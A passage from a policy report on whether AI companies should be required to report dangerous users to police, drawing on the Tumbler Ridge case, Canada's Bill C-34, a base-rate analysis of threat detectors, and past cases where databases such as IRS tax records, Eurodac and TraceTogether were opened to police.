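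Investigators have similar complaints about the reports as a whole. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people in police forces, platforms and the center. Officers said they had far more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which mattered. Of two reports that each describe a single uploaded image, one might lead to a person who is abusing a child and the other to nothing. Some platforms left out basic information about the user, or failed to mark images that people were sharing as a meme or in outrage. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest ranged from about 5 to 8 percent.

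The interviewees still considered the tipline enormously valuable, with good reason, since some of those arrests lead to the rescue of children nobody else was looking for. Possessing this material is also a crime in itself, so a correct match is evidence of an offense, while an unusual bank transfer or a violent conversation with a chatbot may not be.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, its automated systems send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Under a separate policy, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes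 in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems that scan for misuse had detected the account.

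The software had worked. OpenAI employees then discussed whether to alert the Canadian police and decided against it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI said it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". Marc Miller, a federal minister, called the decision "fundamentally a human error", Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports.

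Within days of meeting four ministers in Ottawa, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up a direct line to Canadian police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, made these promises in a letter to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, and wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring cases to police some months earlier. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's first account. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which the company found only after police released her name.

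Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home over concerns about her mental health, and had once seized guns there but later returned them. That history makes a referral look more valuable, because officers could have read it alongside what they already had, but it also shows that information alone didn't lead them to act.

The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The police said that every company they had asked for records had complied. But OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

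### What governments have proposed

The premier of British Columbia asked for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices quickly, according to Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*. Bill C-34, which followed in June 2026, does not include a duty to report.

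The bill's text on the Parliament of Canada site requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The service must direct the user to crisis support with a human. The operator must also file a digital safety plan with a new Digital Safety Commission, describing the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide when to notify the police. The plan must give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances.

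The plan may not contain personal information, and the operator must publish a version that omits the circumstances of each notification. The commission would therefore learn that a company had made, say, 40 referrals, but not the names of the people referred. Of the registries that cover AI users, this is probably the least dangerous to the people it describes, because it collects totals.

Section 52 lets the government prescribe, without a vote in Parliament, further measures for cases in which a user expresses violent intentions. That power seems broad enough to include mandatory reports to the police. The commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. Guidance is less binding than a rule, but a company that ignored it would have to explain why if an attack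 followed. Breaching a commission order can bring a fine of C$20 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*.

The bill borrows one feature from bank reporting: a social media company that tells a user what it did about a harmful post must not mention any report it made to the police. The chatbot sections, 48 to 58, have no such ban and put no limit on what the police may do with a referral.

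C-34 is still in committee, and members will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the argument there is about the bill's age limit for social media and its definition of hate speech. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a change to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor, says in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offenses and C-34 would be enough.

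The European Union already has a broader duty. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The article was written for hosting services, so it is unclear how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot. A 2025 California law instead requires operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they did so. Those reports must not identify users.

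### A hypothetical detector

The difficulty with any duty to report users is that very few of them are dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. The company's detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only one harmless user in 100,000, which would be remarkably accurate. It would still flag about 10,000 harmless users along with 900 dangerous ones.

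The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 real threats. It also wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the nearly one billion harmless people, or about 10,000. If the company sent every flag straight to the police, about 8 percent of the people reported (900 of 10,900) would be real threats.

Suppose employees read each flagged conversation before anyone calls the police. Strict reviewers might refer 90 percent of the real threats and 5 percent of the harmless cases to the police. Lenient reviewers, told to refer anything doubtful, might refer 99 percent of the real threats and 30 percent of the harmless cases.

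| | Real threats reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are true | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 10,000 | 8% | 100 |
| Detector and strict review | 810 | 500 | 62% | 190 |
| Detector and lenient review | 891 | 3,000 | 23% | 109 |

Strict reviewers remove 9,500 harmless people from the reports but also miss 90 real threats. Lenient reviewers catch 81 of those 90 but report 2,500 more harmless people, or about 31 for each additional real threat. Whether that is justified depends on what happens to people after they are reported. A phone call from a trained officer is a small harm compared with a possible massacre, but sending armed police to someone's home in the middle of the night can lead to a death.

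The results depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly flagged one harmless user in 10,000, the strict reviewers would have to read about 101,000 conversations, and only 14 percent of their reports would be true. The reviewers' assumed 5 percent error rate may also be too low, because the harmless conversations that the software wrongly flags, such as those of a crime novelist or a teenager with a dark sense of humor, are the ones a person is most likely to misjudge.

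The detector flagged Van Rootselaar's first account but the reviewers did not report it, so it corresponds to one of the 90 threats that go unreported under strict review. Her second account corresponds to one of the 100 that the detector never flags.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

The best argument for a duty to report is that AI companies already monitor users and decide whom to report, by criteria that outsiders can't check. Solomon said after meeting OpenAI that internal review "is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". A legislature would at least set the threshold in public and apply it to every company, so a killer banned by one company couldn't simply move to another with looser rules. The police can also check a name against earlier calls and gun records, which a company's reviewer can't do.

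Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, replies that the real failure was secrecy. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) proposes that companies disclose their standards and that the public judge them on whether they follow them. C-34's safety plans would do much of this. Transparency would not have stopped OpenAI from setting its threshold too high in June 2025, but it might have led somebody to object earlier.

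Geist also warns that a duty to report conversations would logically extend to emails, texts and documents stored online, since companies carry nearly everything people write. The comparison with email is not quite right, because an email provider only delivers messages, whereas a chatbot answers them. A company whose chatbot discusses an attack with the attacker is therefore more involved than an email provider. But this is a better argument for controlling what the chatbot says, as C-34 does, than for reporting what the user says.

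Banks' experience supports a different worry, that companies would report far too much. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and large penalties give AI companies a strong incentive to be overly cautious at their users' expense. If a company faced a fine for each missed threat and nothing for a false report, its lawyers would choose the lenient reviewers in the table, or no reviewers. Legislators could reduce this pressure by requiring a report only after a human reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible, and by penalizing companies for skipping the review rather than for judging wrongly. The real drawback is that companies would still make the judgment that failed in Tumbler Ridge.

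A reporting duty may also deter people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a doctor, and C-34's crisis referrals depend on such disclosures. The nearest evidence comes from psychotherapy. After a 1976 California ruling, many states required therapists to warn potential victims of dangerous patients. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) found that mandatory warning laws were associated with about 5 percent more homicides, likely because patients said less or therapists avoided risky patients. This is one study of a different relationship, and a law might change the behavior of OpenAI's users less because they already face possible referral. The finding is still reason to doubt that more reporting always improves safety.

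In the United States, a reporting law also couldn't require companies to scan conversations, for the same reason that the CyberTipline law doesn't. A company could then avoid the duty to report by not looking, or by encrypting conversations so that it can't. Most large AI companies would probably keep scanning to avoid lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge, but the most important step would still be voluntary.

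These objections would be weaker if mistaken reports did less harm. Police who receive a CyberTipline report may disclose it only for listed purposes, chiefly enforcing criminal law. None of the proposals for AI companies includes even that limit. A user whom a company wrongly reports for planning violence may also have mentioned buying drugs, working without a visa or seeking an abortion, and police could act on any of it. Legislators could bar police from using a referral for anything except preventing or prosecuting violence, and require them to delete it once they find no threat. In the strict-review example, these rules would protect 500 harmless people a year without missing any of the 810 real threats.

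## Databases later opened to police

The law can limit police use of a record, but a later government may want to lift the limit. US tax returns, the EU's fingerprints of asylum seekers, Singapore's contact-tracing data and Germany's truck-toll records all came with an assurance that officials would use them for one purpose. Police or immigration officers have since gained some access to all but the toll records.

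### The confidentiality of US tax returns

Until 1976 the executive branch decided who in the government could read tax returns. President Nixon's White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list", and after the Watergate scandal Congress took this decision away from the executive with the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which made returns confidential and set out in detail who could see them and why. The Senate committee wrote that tax information deserved essentially the same privacy as papers people keep at home, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

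Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code covers everything the IRS records about a return, including the taxpayer's name and address, and forbids federal employees to disclose any of it unless the Code allows them to. An agency that receives tax data must log any further disclosure, restrict access to staff who need the data, and return or destroy it after use. Willful unauthorized disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties. No US law on AI reporting limits access, use and onward transfer to the same extent.

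Three of the exceptions matter for immigration enforcement:

- Investigators of a nontax crime can get what a taxpayer filed if a federal judge approves. The judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime, and that investigators can't reasonably get the information elsewhere.
- Investigators looking for a fugitive also need a judge's order, and there must already be a federal arrest warrant for a felony.
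- Investigators of a nontax crime don't need a judge for information that the IRS created itself or got from someone other than the taxpayer. The head of their agency sends a written request with the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal statute and the specific reason. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it solely for that case.

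Congress later amended the written-request exception so that it doesn't treat a taxpayer's identity, including the address, as something the taxpayer filed. Without that change, an address would seem to need a judge's order, because it usually comes from the taxpayer's own return. The IRS read the amendment to mean that it could send an address with other records, to identify whose they were, but not an address alone. Its manual called address-only requests invalid. In 2017 the agency told a reporter that it had no authorization to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

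Immigrants without legal status who filed tax returns were therefore relying on two assurances, one that Congress had written into a statute and one that rested on the IRS's reading of one exception. The IRS could change that reading by itself, because it existed only in the agency's manuals and memos.

### The 2025 agreement with immigration enforcement

In February 2025 ICE asked the IRS for information on about 700,000 people with deportation orders, including their addresses, Social Security numbers and relatives. The IRS refused. On April 7 it signed an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, on how ICE could request addresses under the written-request exception. Ten days later the IRS deleted its manual's rule against address-only requests. The government revealed the agreement in a court filing after immigrant groups sued over news reports that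 ICE wanted the addresses.

Deportation is a civil matter, and the exception covers only crimes. The agreement relied on a statute that makes it a crime to willfully stay in the country for more than 90 days after a final deportation order. ICE would therefore have to be investigating each person for that crime or another one it named.

In June, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of its "full alien population", more than 7 million people. An ICE official wrote that the main goal was to add the most recent addresses to ICE's data. The IRS rejected the request because, among other defects, ICE hadn't given a specific reason for each disclosure or properly identified the investigators.

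On June 27 ICE reduced the request to about 1.28 million people. IRS staff were waiting for approval from the official who had overseen the rejection, but Treasury officials told them to ask a different official, who approved the request the same day. On August 7 the IRS sent ICE the last known addresses of 47,289 people, fewer than 4 percent of those on the list.

ICE had named a single employee as "personally and directly engaged" in more than a million investigations. The IRS barely checked the addresses that ICE had to supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that the IRS matched only names and taxpayer numbers for 42,695 people, 90 percent of the total. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number in place of a zip code. The IRS accepted requests that gave the address as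 "Unknown Address" or "Failed to Provide", and a judge later remarked that "Don't Care 12345" would have worked too, according to Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information*.

The IRS admitted the problem in February 2026 and estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the disclosures, or up to about 2,400 people, involved an incomplete address. That figure understates the failure, because the IRS had skipped the address check for everyone it matched by taxpayer number, whether or not ICE had a real address for them.

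Talwani (2026) noted in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* that about 33,000 of the tax addresses updated what ICE already had. An ICE official told the court that the data was on the government computer of one technical employee or contractor, that nobody else had access to it yet, and that it would be marked for use in criminal investigations only. Another ICE official explained that when officers don't have enough evidence for a prosecution, they detain and deport the person instead. A criminal investigation that started with a tax address could easily end that way, and the use limit would then have done little for the taxpayer.

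### What the courts have ruled

The lawsuits raised separate questions about whether the agreement was lawful as written and whether the IRS carried it out lawfully.

In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to block the agreement while the lawsuit continued. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, Edwards (2026) called the text "crystal clear". Under the exception, an address isn't something the taxpayer filed, so the IRS may disclose it in response to a valid request, with or without other information. The plaintiffs cited old IRS manuals and a 1982 conference report from Congress that supported the narrower reading. The court found the legislative history unclear and gave the manuals little weight because they don't have the force of law.

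This reading of the exception makes it seem odd to require a judge's order for finding fugitives, because an agency can now get an address more easily for someone it is merely investigating than for someone wanted on an arrest warrant. The court answered that the fugitive exception gives access to much more than an address. That is fair, but someone looking for a fugitive mainly wants an address.

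The court stressed that the exception still has strict conditions. The government's lawyers had told the court that the IRS wouldn't answer a request that lacked the taxpayer's name and address, but they had to correct that statement two weeks before the ruling.

The challenge to what the IRS actually did has succeeded so far. In November 2025 a district judge in Washington barred the IRS from sending ICE more tax data unless it complied strictly with section 6103. The appeals court upheld that order on September 8, 2026. It found that the IRS's procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, because it didn't require ICE to supply any real address and didn't limit the data to people personally working on each case. The IRS reviewed millions of records automatically, without checking individual cases. When the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, the court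 called this "a gripe with Congress", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The court also reminded officials of the penalties for willful disclosure.

Neither ruling could undo the disclosure of the 47,289 addresses. In February 2026, Judge Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE and the Department of Homeland Security from viewing, copying or using them. The government appealed. *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 7, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns. No appeals ruling had been reported by early December.

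These orders are all preliminary, but for now ICE may request an address only for a particular person, for use by a named investigator in a genuine criminal case. An agency can realistically meet those conditions for hundreds of people but not for a million. At least under the Washington court's reading, the IRS's old assurance that it wouldn't give out an address alone no longer holds. Most of the remaining protection comes from the detailed conditions Congress wrote in 1976. If the exception had said only that the IRS could share data "for criminal investigations", the August transfer would have been much harder to challenge.

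Taxpayers had little chance to object, since the exception gives them no hearing before the IRS discloses an address. Organizations sued on their behalf. The government argued that these groups lacked standing, but it lost because they had members who filed taxes and had deportation orders. The Massachusetts group, which also runs a free tax-preparation service, reported that attendance and revenue fell as fewer people filed. This is a plaintiff's account of its own losses, but it fits the evidence from crime reporting that immigrants avoid agencies they think will share their details.

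After ICE dropped a policy against using health-care data for immigration enforcement, 20 states sued over the sharing of Medicaid records with immigration authorities. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing of those states' data (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*, 2025). A December order let sharing resume for people in the country unlawfully, but only for six basic items such as address, phone number and immigration status (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*). Court filings then showed that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people, which ICE shared with the analytics company Palantir (Joffe-Block, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, 2026). In September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE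 could not have the data of people with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*).

### Eurodac

The EU's asylum rules make one country responsible for each asylum claim, often the one through which the person entered. Since 2003, Eurodac, a central fingerprint database, has helped officials work out which country that is. Every asylum seeker aged 14 or over has to give fingerprints, and the database kept them for ten years. The regulation that set it up allowed officials to use the central data only for allocating claims. This limit was legally binding, but the EU's legislators could amend it.

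The European Commission proposed giving police access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. It argued that police who found an unidentified fingerprint at a crime scene had no efficient way to learn whether another country held a match from an asylum claim. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU on privacy, objected that the Commission hadn't justified singling out asylum seekers, and that having already collected the data was no reason to use it for something else. The UN refugee agency was also concerned, partly because police access could stigmatize asylum seekers. Neither body could veto the proposal, and legislators agreed to it in June 2013. Police access began in July 2015.

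The 2013 regulation came with several conditions:

- Police must first search their own fingerprint databases, those of other member states and the EU's visa database, and find no match.
- The search must concern a specific case of terrorism or another serious crime. Police can't run batches of prints routinely.
- They need a substantiated suspicion that the suspect, perpetrator or victim is someone whose prints are in Eurodac.
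- A separate verifying authority checks each request. It may belong to the same organization as the investigators, though it must act independently. In urgent cases it can check afterwards.

These conditions are stricter than most US states' rules on police access to prescription databases but weaker than a warrant, because no judge has to approve the search. The change also affected people fingerprinted under the old rule. For example, an asylum seeker fingerprinted in 2010 was still in the system when police gained access.

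The EU replaced the regulation in 2024, and the new version has applied since June 12, 2026. Eurodac is now a general migration database. It holds fingerprints from people aged six and over, and now also facial images, names, nationalities and copies of identity documents. It also holds records of people found living in a country illegally, whose prints officials previously checked against the database but did not store there. Records of people who crossed a border irregularly are kept for five years instead of 18 months. The database's stated purposes now include helping countries identify people they want to deport.

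The basic conditions for police searches remain, including a serious crime, a specific case and a check by a verifying authority. A new restriction limits the use of records of children under 14 against them. But these conditions don't limit what the database contains, so a detective in 2026 who meets roughly the same test as one in 2015 can search many more people, with more information on each.

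Legislators voted on all of this in public, so it is hardly function creep in Koops's sense, but the people in Eurodac couldn't vote for those legislators. Someone who learns that police misused their record can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court. Neither can stop a use the regulation allows, unless the EU's Court of Justice rules that the regulation itself violates fundamental rights.

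### TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged signals over Bluetooth and kept a log of nearby users for 25 days. Users who tested positive for COVID-19 uploaded their logs so that health officials could call their close contacts. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same job for people without a suitable phone.

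The privacy statement for Singapore's TraceTogether app said the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the project, said publicly that the data was "purely for contact tracing". No statute enforced this limit. Singapore's data protection law doesn't bind government agencies, and its Criminal Procedure Code lets police order people to hand over data needed for an investigation.

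On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that they could, under the Criminal Procedure Code. The government changed the privacy statement the same day. By then nearly 80 percent of residents were using the app or a token, partly because the government had announced that people would need one or the other to enter many public places. Balakrishnan said that he hadn't thought of the Code when he gave his assurance. Police had already used the power once, in a murder investigation.

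After a public outcry, Singapore's parliament passed a law within a month. It overrides the police's general powers and lets them use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, serious sexual offenses and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. An official who uses the data for anything else can face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The law also required the government to delete the data after the pandemic. In 2023 the government shut the system down and announced that it had deleted the data, apart from records in one murder case.

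The law gave Singaporeans more legal protection than they had in December 2020, when police could have demanded the data for a shoplifting case, but less than the minister had promised. Some opposition politicians thought police should have no access at all, which Australia had already chosen. Weeks after Australia launched its own contact-tracing app in spring 2020, its parliament made it a crime to use the data for anything but contact tracing and a few closely related purposes, such as enforcing that law.

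Singaporeans who had relied on the assurance had no obvious claim in court, because the police were using a power they already had. They learned of the police access only because a legislator asked about it. The government then responded quickly, perhaps because it still needed people to use the app.

### Germany's toll records

Germany has charged trucks a distance-based motorway toll since January 2005. Most trucks carry a unit that uses satellite positioning to identify the stretches of road they have driven, and gantries photograph passing vehicles to detect unpaid tolls. The operator deletes the pictures of cars immediately, but the system still records in detail where trucks go.

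Germany's 2002 toll law allowed the operator to use the data only for the toll. In 2003, before the toll had started, a local court in Gummersbach ruled that investigators could still get data to find a stolen truck. In 2004, legislators added a ban on transferring, using or seizing the data under any other law. The police therefore can't use the code of criminal procedure to get the data, and the toll operator can refuse even a request that a judge has approved.

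Politicians and police chiefs have repeatedly tried to lift the ban, usually after a serious crime. Interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble called for police access in 2005, after a truck driver killed a parking attendant. The head of the federal criminal police made the same call in 2013, after a truck driver spent years shooting at other vehicles on the motorway. Later that year the interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, raised the idea in coalition talks but dropped it after protests.

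The strongest case for lifting the ban came from Endingen in southwestern Germany, where a man killed a 27-year-old jogger in November 2016. Investigators linked the murder to the killing of a student in Kufstein, Austria, nearly three years earlier, and suspected a long-distance truck driver. Austria let police use its toll data, which helped them identify the man. A German court sentenced him to life in prison. The justice minister of the state where the jogger died then asked for German toll data to be available for investigating the most serious crimes.

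The ban survived this too. The 2011 law that replaced the original toll law contains the same sentence, which was still there in 2025. Germany has since given police other means of tracking vehicles, such as license-plate readers for finding suspects, which probably reduced the pressure to lift the ban.

It's hard to say whether Germany made the right choice. An absolute ban keeps police from searching through truck drivers' movements, but it also protects murderers, and a judge could tell the two cases apart. Allowing access only with a warrant, and only for a list of serious crimes like Singapore's, would give up little privacy. The argument against that compromise is that lists grow. Once the operator had a procedure for answering police requests, adding burglary or cargo theft would take a short amendment that few people would notice, whereas ending the ban would take a public fight,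 as it has every time someone has tried.

### Three routes to a second use

These databases acquired a second use in three different ways, and a sentence that blocks one may do nothing about the others.

Officials can widen access to a database by reading an existing exception more broadly, as the IRS did when it reinterpreted section 6103 and edited its manual without a vote in Congress. This is the fastest route and the easiest to miss. Courts can also check it best, because they can compare what officials did with what the statute says, provided the statute is specific. The FRONTIER bill's rule that readers must have "a specific need to know" gives a court much less to compare against than section 6103's list of conditions.

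Purpose limitation gives little protection against legislators, because they can amend the statute and a court will rarely undo the change. The EU took four years to open Eurodac to police, which gave opponents time to make their case and win conditions. A deadline for deleting records helps, because an amendment can't give police access to records that have already been deleted.

Police can gain access through a general power that overrides the assurance. In Singapore, that power already existed when the minister gave the assurance, so nobody had to reinterpret or amend anything. He didn't know it applied. The DEA's subpoenas for prescription records similarly overrode an assurance, in that case a state statute. Legislators can block this route with a sentence like Germany's, which bars transfer, use or seizure of the data under any other law.

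Only Congress can make such a sentence bind a federal agency, though. Police don't need any of the three routes to get New York's AI incident reports, because the state's AI office may already send them to any governmental entity.

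## Reports shielded from use against the reporter

New York officials can use an AI developer's incident report as evidence against the developer. Two other US reporting systems restrict such use, on the theory that people report more frankly when their reports can't hurt them. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and other aviation workers report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and it limits what officials may do with the reports.

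### Why NASA gets the reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

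The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to run a reporting program itself in 1975, but most aviation organizations opposed it. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), people in aviation had cooperated with an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. They also had reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had researchers on human error but no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyze the reports. The new system opened in April 1976.

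### How a report loses its names

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can describe what happened on a form that has a strip for contact details. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, an analyst reads it and may call the pilot with questions. In 1979, about one report in six seemed to need a call. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report. The public can search many of the edited accounts online.

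The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and its regulations forbid using them in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. Returning the identification strip protects the pilot better than a promise, because NASA no longer has the name.

The FAA can still learn of the violation in another way, such as from an air traffic controller, and will then pursue it. The stamped strip becomes useful at this point. The FAA may record that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of the following are true:

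- the violation was unintentional;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA tells people not to use its Aviation Safety Reporting System to report accidents or crimes such as hijacking and drug running. NASA forwards any such report it receives, with the names still attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department, reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and the FAA receives both.

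The aviation shield covers mistakes and near misses but not accidents. New York's AI law mostly requires reports of incidents that have already harmed someone, so a legislature that copied the aviation terms would leave most of those reports unprotected. The terms would suit reports of AI near misses much better, but the state laws require few of them.

### What the reports achieve

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports. NASA sent 36 alerts that month to organizations that could fix a problem.

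In 1979 an alert from the system led a major airport to resurface a runway that pilots had reported as dangerously slick in wet weather. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps crews from distracting one another at critical moments. It doesn't estimate how many accidents the system has prevented, and calls that number "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so much else changed in those years that the trend doesn't show how much the system contributed.

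Early opinions were also split. For a 1979 evaluation, aviation groups named significant safety benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. Neither was a neutral judge, because the aviation groups liked the immunity and the FAA didn't.

Reporting to NASA is voluntary, which limits what anyone can learn from the totals. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Fifty reports about one runway are a good reason to inspect it, but they don't show that it is more dangerous than a runway with ten. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a similar scheme with the same problem. Reports to that scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, that winter weather may have raised the earlier figures,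 or that fewer people may have bothered to report.

In a voluntary system, the shield also has to motivate people to report, as a penalty does in a mandatory one. Pilots often file to get the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS reports*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. If the FAA abolished the waiver, many of them would probably stop. Under a mandatory registry, an AI developer has to report anyway, so a shield would do less to increase the number of reports and would mainly affect how much information they contain.

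### The cyber reporting law and its missing rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report cyber incidents and limits how those reports can be used against them. Companies will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The government had relied on voluntary reports until the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks raised doubts about how much it was missing.

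These duties aren't in force, because CISA hasn't issued the final rule that settles who must report and what. It published a proposal in April 2024 and originally had until September 2025 to finish the rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It postponed the rule until at least May 2026, then set a September target, which it also missed. CISA sent the rule to White House reviewers on October 1, and they still had it on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). No report of its publication had appeared by early December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

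A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security upset the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). But most of the delay seems to come from three disputes with industry:

- **Scope.** The proposal covers every company in 16 sectors that isn't a small business, and some that are. CISA's estimate was about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).
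- **Definitions.** A covered company would have to report a serious incident even if the systems affected had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Critics say this would bury CISA in reports of little value.
- **Overlap.** Companies already report cyber incidents to other regulators. The law lets them skip the report to CISA if they have sent a substantially similar one to another federal agency that shares its reports with CISA. But the proposal didn't identify any existing duty that would qualify.

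*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings in June at which CISA asked critics for specific wording but didn't commit to changes. Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The draft isn't public, so outsiders can't check his claim.

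### What section 681e protects

The shield doesn't depend on how CISA settles these disputes, because Congress put it in the statute. Section 681e of title 6 of the U.S. Code begins with a use limit. Federal agencies may receive, keep and use information from a report "solely" for these purposes:

- cybersecurity;
- identifying a cyber threat, its source, or a security vulnerability;
- responding to or preventing a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
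- responding to or preventing a serious threat to a minor, such as sexual exploitation;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a crime that arises out of a reported incident, or certain other crimes listed in an earlier cybersecurity law.

Some items on the list are broad, especially "serious economic harm". But the list leaves out general tax and immigration enforcement, so an official who noticed signs of unpaid taxes in a report would have no clear authority to pursue them. Most AI reporting laws have no such list.

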